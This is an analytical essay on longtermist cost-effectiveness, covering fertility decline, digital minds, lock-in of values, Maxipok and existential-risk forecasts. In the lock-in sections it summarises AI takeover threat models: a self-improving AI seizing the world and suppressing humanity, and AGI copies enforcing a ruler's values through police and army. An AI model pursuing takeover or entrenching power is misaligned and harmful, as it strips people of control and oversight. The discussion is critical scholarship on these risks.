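The projection of 30 billion requires fertility to stay below replacement until almost nobody is left. Quiggin (2025), reviewing Spears and Geruso's book in *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, notes that assuming fertility stays low indefinitely implies that the population will fall towards zero. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that later generations will want more children.

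The evidence favours Geruso and Spears for the next few generations. Among women born since 1950, average lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and has not risen above 2 again in any of them. Geruso and Spears also cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance that global fertility will remain below replacement through 2300.

However, even a late recovery in fertility could greatly increase the number of future lives. Spears and colleagues estimate that if fertility starts rising to replacement in 2175, the population could settle at two to four billion. Two billion people at a time, each living 100 years, would make 2 × 10¹³ lives over 10,000 centuries. That is a fifth of the restricted estimate and more than 600 times the 30 billion expected without a recovery. Even a 10% chance of such a recovery adds 2 × 10¹² expected lives, and AI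 safety would then save 2 lives per $100, eighty times as many as nets.

This calculation assumes that humanity lasts for a million years once its numbers stabilise. If we give only a 1% probability to humanity staying safe for that long, independent of whether fertility recovers, the benefit falls to 0.02 lives per $100. So low fertility seriously weakens the argument when combined with high background risk, but much less by itself. Lasting safety and fertility recovery may not be independent, since a civilisation with the technology to protect itself for a million years might also find it easy to raise more children.

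Fertility could recover if some groups have large families and their children do too, because these groups would make up a growing share of the population and eventually raise the average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that projections should account for the inheritance of fertility. This reply to Geruso and Spears must assume that some group's fertility stays above replacement and that enough of its children remain in the group.

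Demographers doubt both assumptions. Fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, including all sixteen subdivisions of India's population that Geruso and Spears examine, and children often leave their parents' way of life. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that passing high fertility from parents to children does not guarantee population growth. Geruso and Spears cite Vogl's finding that differences in fertility between families raise the average by only 4% in low-fertility populations, which would increase an average of 1.66 children per woman to about 1.73. They also cite Warren's simulations, in which a high-fertility minority needs around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

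The population can dwindle away only if every group's fertility stays below replacement, or falls below it before the group becomes large. The evidence makes it unlikely that groups with higher fertility will reverse the decline by 2300, but it is a much weaker guide to the year 3000. The seven centuries between those dates are long by demographers' standards but very short compared with a million years.

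Technology might also make children easier to have. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. This is good evidence against expecting much from another convenience, but weaker evidence about artificial wombs and machines that could bring up children, because births would then no longer depend on how many people are willing to be parents. Geruso and Spears accept that such technologies are possible but doubt that anyone should be confident of getting them within 300 years, before there are too few scientists and engineers to develop them.

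### Digital minds and small credences

Human fertility would no longer matter if most future people were digital. Greaves and MacAskill's scenario for an Earth with digital life has 10¹⁸ future lives, ten thousand times as many as the restricted estimate. Thorstad points out that digital minds could be designed to value expansion, so they would be much more likely than humans to approach their carrying capacity. He adds that someone who relies on these numbers may have to put the development and safety of digital populations ahead of the welfare of future humans.

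To use this reply, a longtermist must assume that computers can be conscious, that somebody will create and maintain vast numbers of conscious ones, and that their lives will be good. Demographic data can't show whether any of these assumptions is true.

She needn't think it likely, either. AI safety beats nets by a factor of ten if the expected number of future lives is 2.5 × 10¹¹, and a credence of one in four million in the digital Earth is enough to produce that number. A future of 10¹⁴ human lives requires a credence of 0.25%, and one of 10²⁴ lives of any kind requires only one in four trillion. Geruso and Spears's projection therefore can't refute the argument by itself, because it describes what happens if fertility follows a given path and doesn't rule out others. But a longtermist who accepts the projection can no longer treat a million years of ten billion people per century as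 the cautious case, and must defend her credence in a recovery or in digital minds.

### Would the lives be good?

Suppose that the future population will be very large. Preventing extinction is then valuable only if the good in those lives outweighs the bad, counting every being whose welfare matters morally. (Whether creating good lives is a benefit at all is a separate question.)

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets out the case for optimism before questioning it. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and more people have clean water, enough food and decent housing. Violence may have declined. Peter Singer argues that humanity's moral circle, the set of beings people consider worthy of moral concern, has expanded from the tribe to all human beings. Few human lives seem so bad that it would have been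 better never to be born.

The preprint's main reason for doubt is that forecasts become unreliable long before the far future. Philip Tetlock, who studied expert predictions about politics and economics for twenty years, found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the course of history because it depends on future discoveries, which we can't know in advance.

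These arguments don't show that good and bad futures are equally likely. We may have no idea who will govern a country in fifty years, but we can still expect its people to prefer health to pain and to act on that preference. People try to improve their own lives, which gives us some reason to expect that those with power over their circumstances will live well.

That reason doesn't extend to beings without power. Many philosophers think most farmed animals have lives worse than nothing. The owners of digital minds might find it profitable to make them suffer, or might not know that the minds can suffer. Suppose a future has ten farmed animals for every human, and each animal's life is a fifth as bad as a human life is good. The animals' suffering is twice as great as the humans' happiness, so the total is negative even though every human is happy.

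Wild animals raise a further problem. The preprint reports a prevailing view among specialists that these animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. But most would survive human extinction, so their suffering counts against human survival only to the extent that humans would add to it, for example by spreading wildlife to other planets. If humans would reduce it, that counts in favour of human survival.

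### Errors of size and errors of sign

Let p be the probability that the future will be good if humanity survives, and suppose that a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good. If N is the number of good lives in a good future, the expected value of survival, measured in good lives, is

pN − (1 − p)N = (2p − 1)N

| Probability that the future is good | N = 10¹⁴ | N = 10¹⁸ | N = 10²⁴ |
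|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 50.1% | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 49.9% | −2 × 10¹¹ | −2 × 10¹⁵ | −2 × 10²¹ |

Someone who overestimates N by a factor of a million is wrong about how much survival is worth, but may still be right to promote it, because whether survival is good or bad depends on whether p is above or below 50%. If she believes p is 50.1% when she should believe it is 49.9%, she is promoting something bad, and a larger N makes her mistake worse. If p is exactly 50%, the size of N makes no difference.

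The same formula shows how much optimism the argument needs. If an action would save M times as many lives as nets in a future that was certain to be good, it still matches nets as long as p is at least ½ + 1/(2M). For the restricted AI estimate, M is 4,000 and p must be at least 50.0125%. For the margin of 34 that came from a 1% credence in lasting safety, p must be at least about 51.5%. A moderate optimist can easily accept these figures, but they hold only if a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good. If it would be ten times as bad, survival has positive expected value only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

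*Axiological Cluelessness* considers the case where we know nothing about the far future's value and should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The long-term value of survival is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of the people whom extinction would kill. The preprint applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme against pandemics. Eight billion people would lose an average of 50 years each, so preventing extinction would save 4 × 10¹¹ life-years instead of 10¹⁶. Using the survey figures, which are the most favourable to the programme, the preprint calculates a cost of $32 to $126 per life-year, close to the $100 benchmark for global health.

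That calculation seems to leave out the assumption that the programme prevents only 1% of catastrophes. With the 1% included, the lowest cost is about $3,100, and the programme fails in every case.

The same omission affects the preprint's more reassuring result, that the programme beats the benchmark on four of six estimates if there is a 50.1% chance that the future is good. On the original estimates, the fourth-cheapest figure is $31 per life-year, so the expected benefit can shrink only about 3.2-fold before the cost passes $100 per life-year. To stay within that limit, the chance of a good future must be at least about 66%. It must be at least about 81% if, as the preprint supposes, good futures are spread evenly from slightly to extremely good, and bad ones from slightly to extremely bad. The case for this programme is therefore much more sensitive to doubts about the future than the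 preprint says.

The preprint also calculates how high p must be for survival to have an expected value of at least 10¹⁴ lives. A probability of 50.01% is enough for a population of 10¹⁸, but a population of 10¹⁴ requires certainty, and no probability is high enough for a population of 30 billion. These differences partly reflect the choice of target, since 10¹⁴ lives can't be worth 10¹⁴ unless all of them are good.

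Greaves and MacAskill reply that work on risks such as the lock-in of bad values avoids this problem, because a civilisation will exist either way. The preprint accepts this reply but says these risks are probably harder to reduce than extinction risk.

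## Does the same reasoning work for locked-in values?

The argument about value lock-in has the same structure as the argument about extinction. In both, an action now can change the odds between two lasting states, one better than the other. Someone who isn't sure that human survival would be good on balance can still care which kind of civilisation survives.

Greaves and MacAskill give two examples, both involving artificial superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. In the first, an AI system with roughly human abilities repeatedly redesigns itself until it is superintelligent. Whatever its goals, it will probably achieve more of them with more resources and nobody able to stop it, so it takes over the world and kills or permanently suppresses humanity. The second example is the authoritarian leader who leaves power to an artificial successor.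 He could write his goals into the successor, let it learn them from his speech and behaviour, or scan his brain and run a copy on a computer.

Either future could be large. A ruler who wanted to build the grandest possible temples would want the resources of many stars and an enormous workforce, which might consist of conscious machines whose welfare matters.

The takeover example also affects the largest figure in Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the trillion lives per $100 for AI safety. That figure depends on an AI catastrophe being at least as bad as extinction. If the machines then built a large civilisation of their own, the catastrophe would be that bad only if their civilisation had zero or negative value. If it was worth half as much as a human one, preventing the takeover would be worth half as much as preventing extinction.

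In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill uses this point against people who think that only extinction has predictable effects on the far future. An AI takeover would probably replace one civilisation with another, so they can't call it a long-term loss without judging one lasting civilisation worse than another. If they can make that judgement about machines and humans, they need a reason not to make it about two human regimes.

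### How could values last for a million years?

"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that values could last so long. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. MacAskill recounts their argument in the Forethought essay by imagining a single dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution forever. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, stores copies of it in many places, and regularly reloads the original to check that the working versions haven't drifted.

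Copying protects the AGI's goals against accidental damage. Suppose there are ten copies, and each has a 1% chance of being damaged between yearly checks. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same year is 10⁻²⁰, so this is unlikely to happen even once in a million years. But the failures may not be independent, since every copy has the same hidden flaws and an attacker who can alter one may be able to alter them all. Backups also preserve any mistake made at the start, so if the AGI's goals differ slightly from the ones its makers intended, comparing the copies with the original won't reveal the error.

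Even perfectly preserved goals need interpreting. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. An AGI might interpret its own constitution more consistently than they did, but it would have to apply it to situations that nobody had imagined when it was trained, and small differences in interpretation could produce very different societies.

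The next step is to enforce the values without human successors. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime might even choose the preferences of its future citizens, who would then support it without surveillance. This step assumes that machines control all the force that matters and that the ruler never chooses to give up control. Enforcement could fail early, while the ruler still depends on engineers and officers who might disobey, or later, if the copies of Stalin distrusted one another as much as Stalin distrusted his colleagues.

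Finally, the regime must have no outside rival able to destroy it. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Several powers could also coexist permanently if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks star systems may be this easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could keep them. But castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a better way to attack. MacAskill replies that civilisation may eventually discover every important technology, after which no new methods of attack would appear. Nobody knows how far away that point is, or whether a regime could remain secure until then.

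A regime wouldn't need all of this from the beginning. If it can secure power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Seventeen such stages would last more than a million years. If each has a 90% chance of success, the regime has a 17% chance of completing them all. For an even chance, each stage would need a 96% chance of success. Since every stage is twice as long as the one before, the yearly risk of losing power has to halve each time to keep the chance of success the same.

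### The factors that extinction doesn't need

An extinct species stays extinct without any effort, while a locked-in regime has to come about and then keep going. Suppose one action lowers the probability of extinction by Δ, and another raises the probability that the better of two sets of values prevails by the same Δ, if values become locked in at all. The first is worth Δ × V, where V is the value of the future if humanity survives. The second is worth

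Δ × a × h × d × V

where a is the probability that lock-in comes, h is the probability that it holds for as long as civilisation lasts, and d is the difference between the two futures as a fraction of V.

If there is a 10% chance that lock-in happens, a 50% chance that it holds, and a difference of 20% of the future's value, then a × h × d is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the action is worth 1% as much as an equal shift in extinction risk. This could still be a lot. If $1 billion moved the odds by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose for AI safety, their restricted margin of 4,000 over bednets would become 40. But the margin of 34 that came from a 1% credence in lasting safety would fall to 0.34, so bednets would do more good.

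This calculation assumes that we know which set of values is better. If we pick the better one with probability c, and a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, we must also multiply by 2c − 1. At 75% this halves the result, and at 50% nothing is left. (How anyone could know c is part of the general problem of cluelessness.)

| Lock-in comes | It holds | Difference in value | We pick the better values | Value compared with an equal cut in extinction risk |
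|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 75% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 0.004% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks that most futures will fall far short of the best might choose something like the third row, and someone who expects history to continue much as before might choose the fourth. If the worse future is full of suffering, d can be greater than 100%. If it is as bad as the better future is good, d is 200%, and the result in the first row rises from 1% to 10%.

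The 50% chance of holding is a demanding assumption, because it requires a risk of collapse of only about 0.007% per century over the 10,000 centuries of the restricted estimate. A regime with a constant 1% risk per century would last a hundred centuries on average, or 1% of that future. Tarsney expects the effects of reforming institutions or changing values to be easier to undo than human survival, so the events that cancel them should be more common. He also suggests that civilisations may move unpredictably between good and bad conditions. In that case lock-in would not hold, but survival might also be worth little on average.

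Extinction may also be less final than it seems. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If each has an independent 50% chance, our region would stay empty a quarter of the time after human extinction. Assuming the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less, and the lock-in action in the first row would be worth 4% as much as preventing extinction instead of 1%.

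However, this reasoning works best if civilisation's future is in space, where whoever arrives will use the same stars. If humanity would last for a million years on Earth, a species that evolved 50 million years from now could exist whether or not we had survived for that long, so it would not make up for the million years we lost.

The formula also leaves out cost. In the first row, work on lock-in would match work on extinction if each dollar shifted the odds a hundred times as much. That is possible for a neglected problem, but Greaves and MacAskill give no separate estimate of what it would cost to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

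### Is it enough to avoid catastrophe?

Bostrom's Maxipok rule, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, already covers the worst kinds of lock-in, since a permanent totalitarian regime would destroy most of humanity's potential. But it ignores smaller differences between futures that avoid catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that these can matter just as much. They divide the value of an action into two parts:

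(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript 1 means we take the action, and 0 means we waste the money or time instead. The first part, which is the only one Maxipok considers, is the value of making catastrophe less likely. The second is the value of making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen.

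Their main example is a choice about whether to form a strong world government when small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. The government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The first part of the formula is +1% of the future's value and the second is −5%. Following Maxipok would mean forming the government, even though this would lose 4% of the future's value overall.

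The example assumes the harm is certain to last forever. If authoritarian control had only a 10% chance of becoming permanent and otherwise did little lasting harm, the expected loss would be 0.5% and Maxipok would give the right answer. So the example shows the rule can fail, but how often it fails depends on the same uncertain probabilities as before.

A defender of Maxipok could reply that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best, and that nothing we do will produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. One reason to believe it is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. As people grow richer, their selfish wants are easier to satisfy, so even a weak desire to do good might determine most of their spending. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the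 wish to collect star systems, and that people who do want to do good may be wrong about what it is. An immortal dictator could also avoid hearing any moral argument that might change his mind.

Another reason is that value might have an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth seems nearly as good as a future could be. Few of us would trade that future for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. But it is much harder to believe that suffering has a limit, and if it has none, bad futures could still differ enormously.

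Dichotomy might also be true if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than any other likely use, because a future without it would then be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best use is that much better, but they point out that several groups might divide space among themselves. If only one group used its share in the best way, the value of the future would depend on the size of that share, which could be anywhere from none of space to all of it. This is their best argument, because it works whether or not the best use is thousands of times better. It requires the groups to keep their shares, so it depends on defence remaining easier than attack.

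They also say that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, without calculating either probability. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary posted in January 2026, they add that people can influence which values become locked in, when, and whether this happens at all. They want altruists to work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

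Critics have objected that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which a few counterexamples don't refute. MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any near-best action is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. To show that people should abandon the rule of thumb, they would have to show that following a different one would do more good. Their own proposal, to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that occur, is harder to follow because it requires people to rank civilisations as well as keep one going.

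### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues more broadly for improving the futures in which humanity survives. He supposes that we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if we avoid it, the future will be only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best future's value. Ensuring that a surviving civilisation achieved the best future would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

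The ratio depends heavily on the 10%. If we should expect a surviving civilisation to achieve 80% of what is possible, the two problems are equally large. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for a low figure partly by treating the value of a future as a product of several factors. A civilisation that did half as well as possible on each of five factors would achieve only 1/32 of the best future's value, about 3%, even if its citizens were delighted with it. Someone who doubts that a world of happy, free people could fall 97% short of the best future will reject either multiplying the factors or using the best future as the standard.

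MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated than one that was never in danger. The futures we save may therefore be worse than average, in which case multiplying separate averages would again give the wrong answer.

All these numbers measure the size of the problem, but not how much of it a given amount of money could solve. Solving a hundredth of the quality problem would be worth slightly more than removing a third of the risk of catastrophe, but it might cost far more. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view and claims only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he accepts that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and calls his own suggestions only potential ones. They include preventing dictatorship after AGI, making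 major agreements expire unless governments renew them, and deciding what rights AI systems should have. These are sensible subjects for research, but nobody has yet given them a cost per unit of risk reduced to compare with the figures for asteroids or pandemics.

### How long have values and institutions lasted?

Few regimes have lasted more than a few centuries, which seems to be evidence against lock-in. Forethought's essay compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Past change doesn't guarantee future change if its causes, such as death, conquest and new inventions, are about to disappear. This is a fair answer to the claim that lock-in is impossible, but it also means that history provides little evidence for lock-in.

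MacAskill uses history to show that powerful people try to entrench their values. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot all purged their rivals.

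These cases are good evidence that people will try to lock in their values, but mixed evidence that they will succeed. Mary's restoration of Catholicism ended when she died after a five-year reign, Pol Pot was in power for less than four years, and the Nazi regime lasted twelve. Only the destruction of the Cathars has lasted for centuries, and it needed no further effort once the sect was gone. It may be much easier to eliminate a set of values permanently than to keep one dominant, which would make the loss of moral diversity a more realistic danger than an eternal regime.

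Some values have lasted much longer. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may already have shaped the far future, because their liberal ideas have survived in a recognisable form for over 250 years and might guide the first country to build superintelligence. According to a review in the philosophy magazine The Philosopher, *What We Owe the Future* also uses China's Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC, as an example of how changes in values can persist. The Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism, a school of thought from that period, and it influenced Chinese government for about two thousand years.

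These successes were chosen in hindsight, and reforms that were forgotten are much harder to count. The people behind the successes also couldn't have known which of their ideas would last. And a value that lasted might have prevailed anyway, in which case nobody's action made a lasting difference. MacAskill argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists, but that is hard to establish, even though abolition is one of the best-documented changes in history.

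Suppose, generously, that a deliberate reform could last as long as Confucian government did, about 2,000 years. That is 0.2% of the million years in the restricted estimate. If the reform made life 20% better for ten billion people per century throughout that time, it would be worth as much as 40 billion lives. Spending $1 billion to raise its chance of success by 0.001 percentage points would then be worth 0.04 lives per $100, or 1.6 times as much as bednets. So even with the longest persistence found in history, the reform would be about as cost-effective as bednets. A much larger advantage would depend on future technology making values last far longer than they ever have.

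### Could steering values fix the wrong ones?

If values are about to become permanent, everyone with power has a reason to ensure that their own values win. MacAskill observes that leaving values open to change may seem reckless to a liberal who fears that fascists will take over. A fascist could reason the same way about liberals. Both would feel equally certain, so their certainty is no evidence that c, the probability of picking the better values, is high. If well-meaning Europeans had been able to fix their values permanently in 1700, they would probably have preserved slavery and the subjection of women.

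MacAskill therefore thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to any one vision of the future now. He would rather we reach what he calls viatopia, a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society can work out where to go next. He also warns against designing our successors to share our opinions, because moral progress may depend on new generations seeing things differently from their parents.

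Keeping options open can require a lot of control. Forethought points out that a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. A temporary ban on such claims would help only if someone could enforce it against the most powerful states and companies, and an institution strong enough to do that could itself become permanent.

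Postponing a decision also improves it only if the people who decide later are likely to choose better than we would. They may have better arguments and more information, but a dictator may have taken power by then. Preventing a global dictatorship is the easiest goal to defend, since people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to his critics. But MacAskill and Assadi's world government illustrates how this goal can conflict with preventing extinction, because it may be harder to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen that kills everyone if power stays divided.

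## Can we know how much, and in which direction, our actions change the odds?

Whether the aim is to prevent extinction or a permanent dictatorship, the argument needs an estimate of Δp, such as Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Surveys and forecasting tournaments provide some evidence about the risk. We have much less evidence about how the money would change that risk, and some philosophers doubt we can even tell whether it would help or harm.

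### How far do estimates of the risk differ?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the results as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe, describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group and could revise them. The two groups also debated each other, and the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts.

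According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. The institute's research director defines a catastrophe in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing the evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where a wrong answer won't embarrass anyone for decades.

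Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that includes many longtermists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, but couldn't say by how much.

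The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks whether the people who predict nearer events well agree about extinction, using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that already have answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change. So far, the results give us little reason to trust one group's view of extinction over the other's.

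Researchers have since asked other people similar questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something like it, and 10% on one version of the question. The group surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, says that about 10% of those invited responded and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimates the risk of a catastrophe in a slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin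 and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people attending a Harvard event about a book that Soares co-wrote.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of human power from AI | 10% |
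| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026, after the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded | 70% |

Only the first two rows are about extinction alone. The last row shows how easily estimates can move. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate after a single event and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The audience was also self-selected. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are not, based on a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what keeps them up at night. But a researcher can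 put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else.

Taken at face value, these numbers support Greaves and MacAskill's claim that a 0.1% risk from AI is a cautious assumption. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, according to figures a commenter took from the tournament report. But the estimates are much less useful for deciding where to spend money. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's guesses in *The Precipice*, which cover existential risk more broadly, make pathogens thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. For a donor choosing between the two causes, the estimates of their relative danger differ by a factor of more than 200.

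Very low risk estimates are especially vulnerable to errors in the reasoning behind them. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only if its reasoning is correct. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand in that case, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

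This matters for the combination of beliefs on which Greaves and MacAskill admit their case would fail, which is that there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, that the risk from AI is 0.001%, and that spending removes only 0.001% of that risk. Someone with these beliefs might also think there is a 5% chance that her argument for the low risk is wrong, and that the risk is 1% if so. Her overall estimate of the risk would then rise to about 0.05%, and AI safety spending would save 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets. She may also be wrong about how much the spending achieves, and about whether it does any good at all.

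### What would the money change?

Someone could put the risk from AI at 10% and still think another billion dollars wouldn't reduce it. To find the benefit, we need to know what share of the risk the money would remove, and we can't get that from forecasters' estimates of the total.

Even for asteroids, which astronomers can count, Greaves and MacAskill had to assume how much advance warning would help, and for AI they had to guess the whole effect. Researchers can test bednets by comparing deaths in villages with and without them, but they can't run a similar comparison to learn whether funding AI safety prevents extinction. They can test whether a programme achieves an intermediate goal, such as detecting an outbreak earlier, but must then judge how much this lowers the risk of extinction.

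The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a partial check. Its median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points lower in the slow scenario than in the rapid one. If the speed of progress caused that whole difference, spending that made the slow scenario more likely by one in 8,000, and the rapid one less likely by the same amount, would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which matches Greaves and MacAskill's guess. That seems a small shift for $1 billion, but the estimates are about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, most of which might leave survivors who could rebuild. The two scenarios may also differ in ways that no donor could change, and the panel didn't estimate how far spending could change the speed of progress.

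### Why the most promising guess is probably too high

Even if our guesses aren't too high on average, the option we rate highest will probably turn out worse than we guessed. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. An option can look best because it is good or because we have overestimated it, so when we choose whatever looks best, we tend to choose something we have overestimated.

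The effect can be large when the estimates are poor. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The project that looks best will typically look about thirty times as good as it is. With a hundred projects, it will look about three hundred times as good. AI safety has the highest estimate of Greaves and MacAskill's four cases and the least data, as we would expect if the curse were inflating the estimates. Their deliberately low figures may compensate for it. GiveWell also chose nets from many candidates, but the errors in its estimates should be much smaller because it can use trial results.

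Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, proposed a way to correct for noisy estimates in a 2011 blog post about charity. Before looking at any estimate for a project, a donor has some idea of how good such projects usually are, which statisticians call a prior. She should move from the prior towards the estimate, but only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies. If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

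(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the average of the prior, s is its spread, x is the new estimate and e is the typical size of its error.

Suppose nets have a value of 1, and projects average 1 with a spread of 1. An estimate of 2 with a typical error of 2 then gives an adjusted value of 1.2, and an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 10 gives 1.09. The restricted AI figure, 4,000 times as good as nets, gives 1.0002 if its typical error is 4,000. When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a more extravagant estimate should raise our valuation less.

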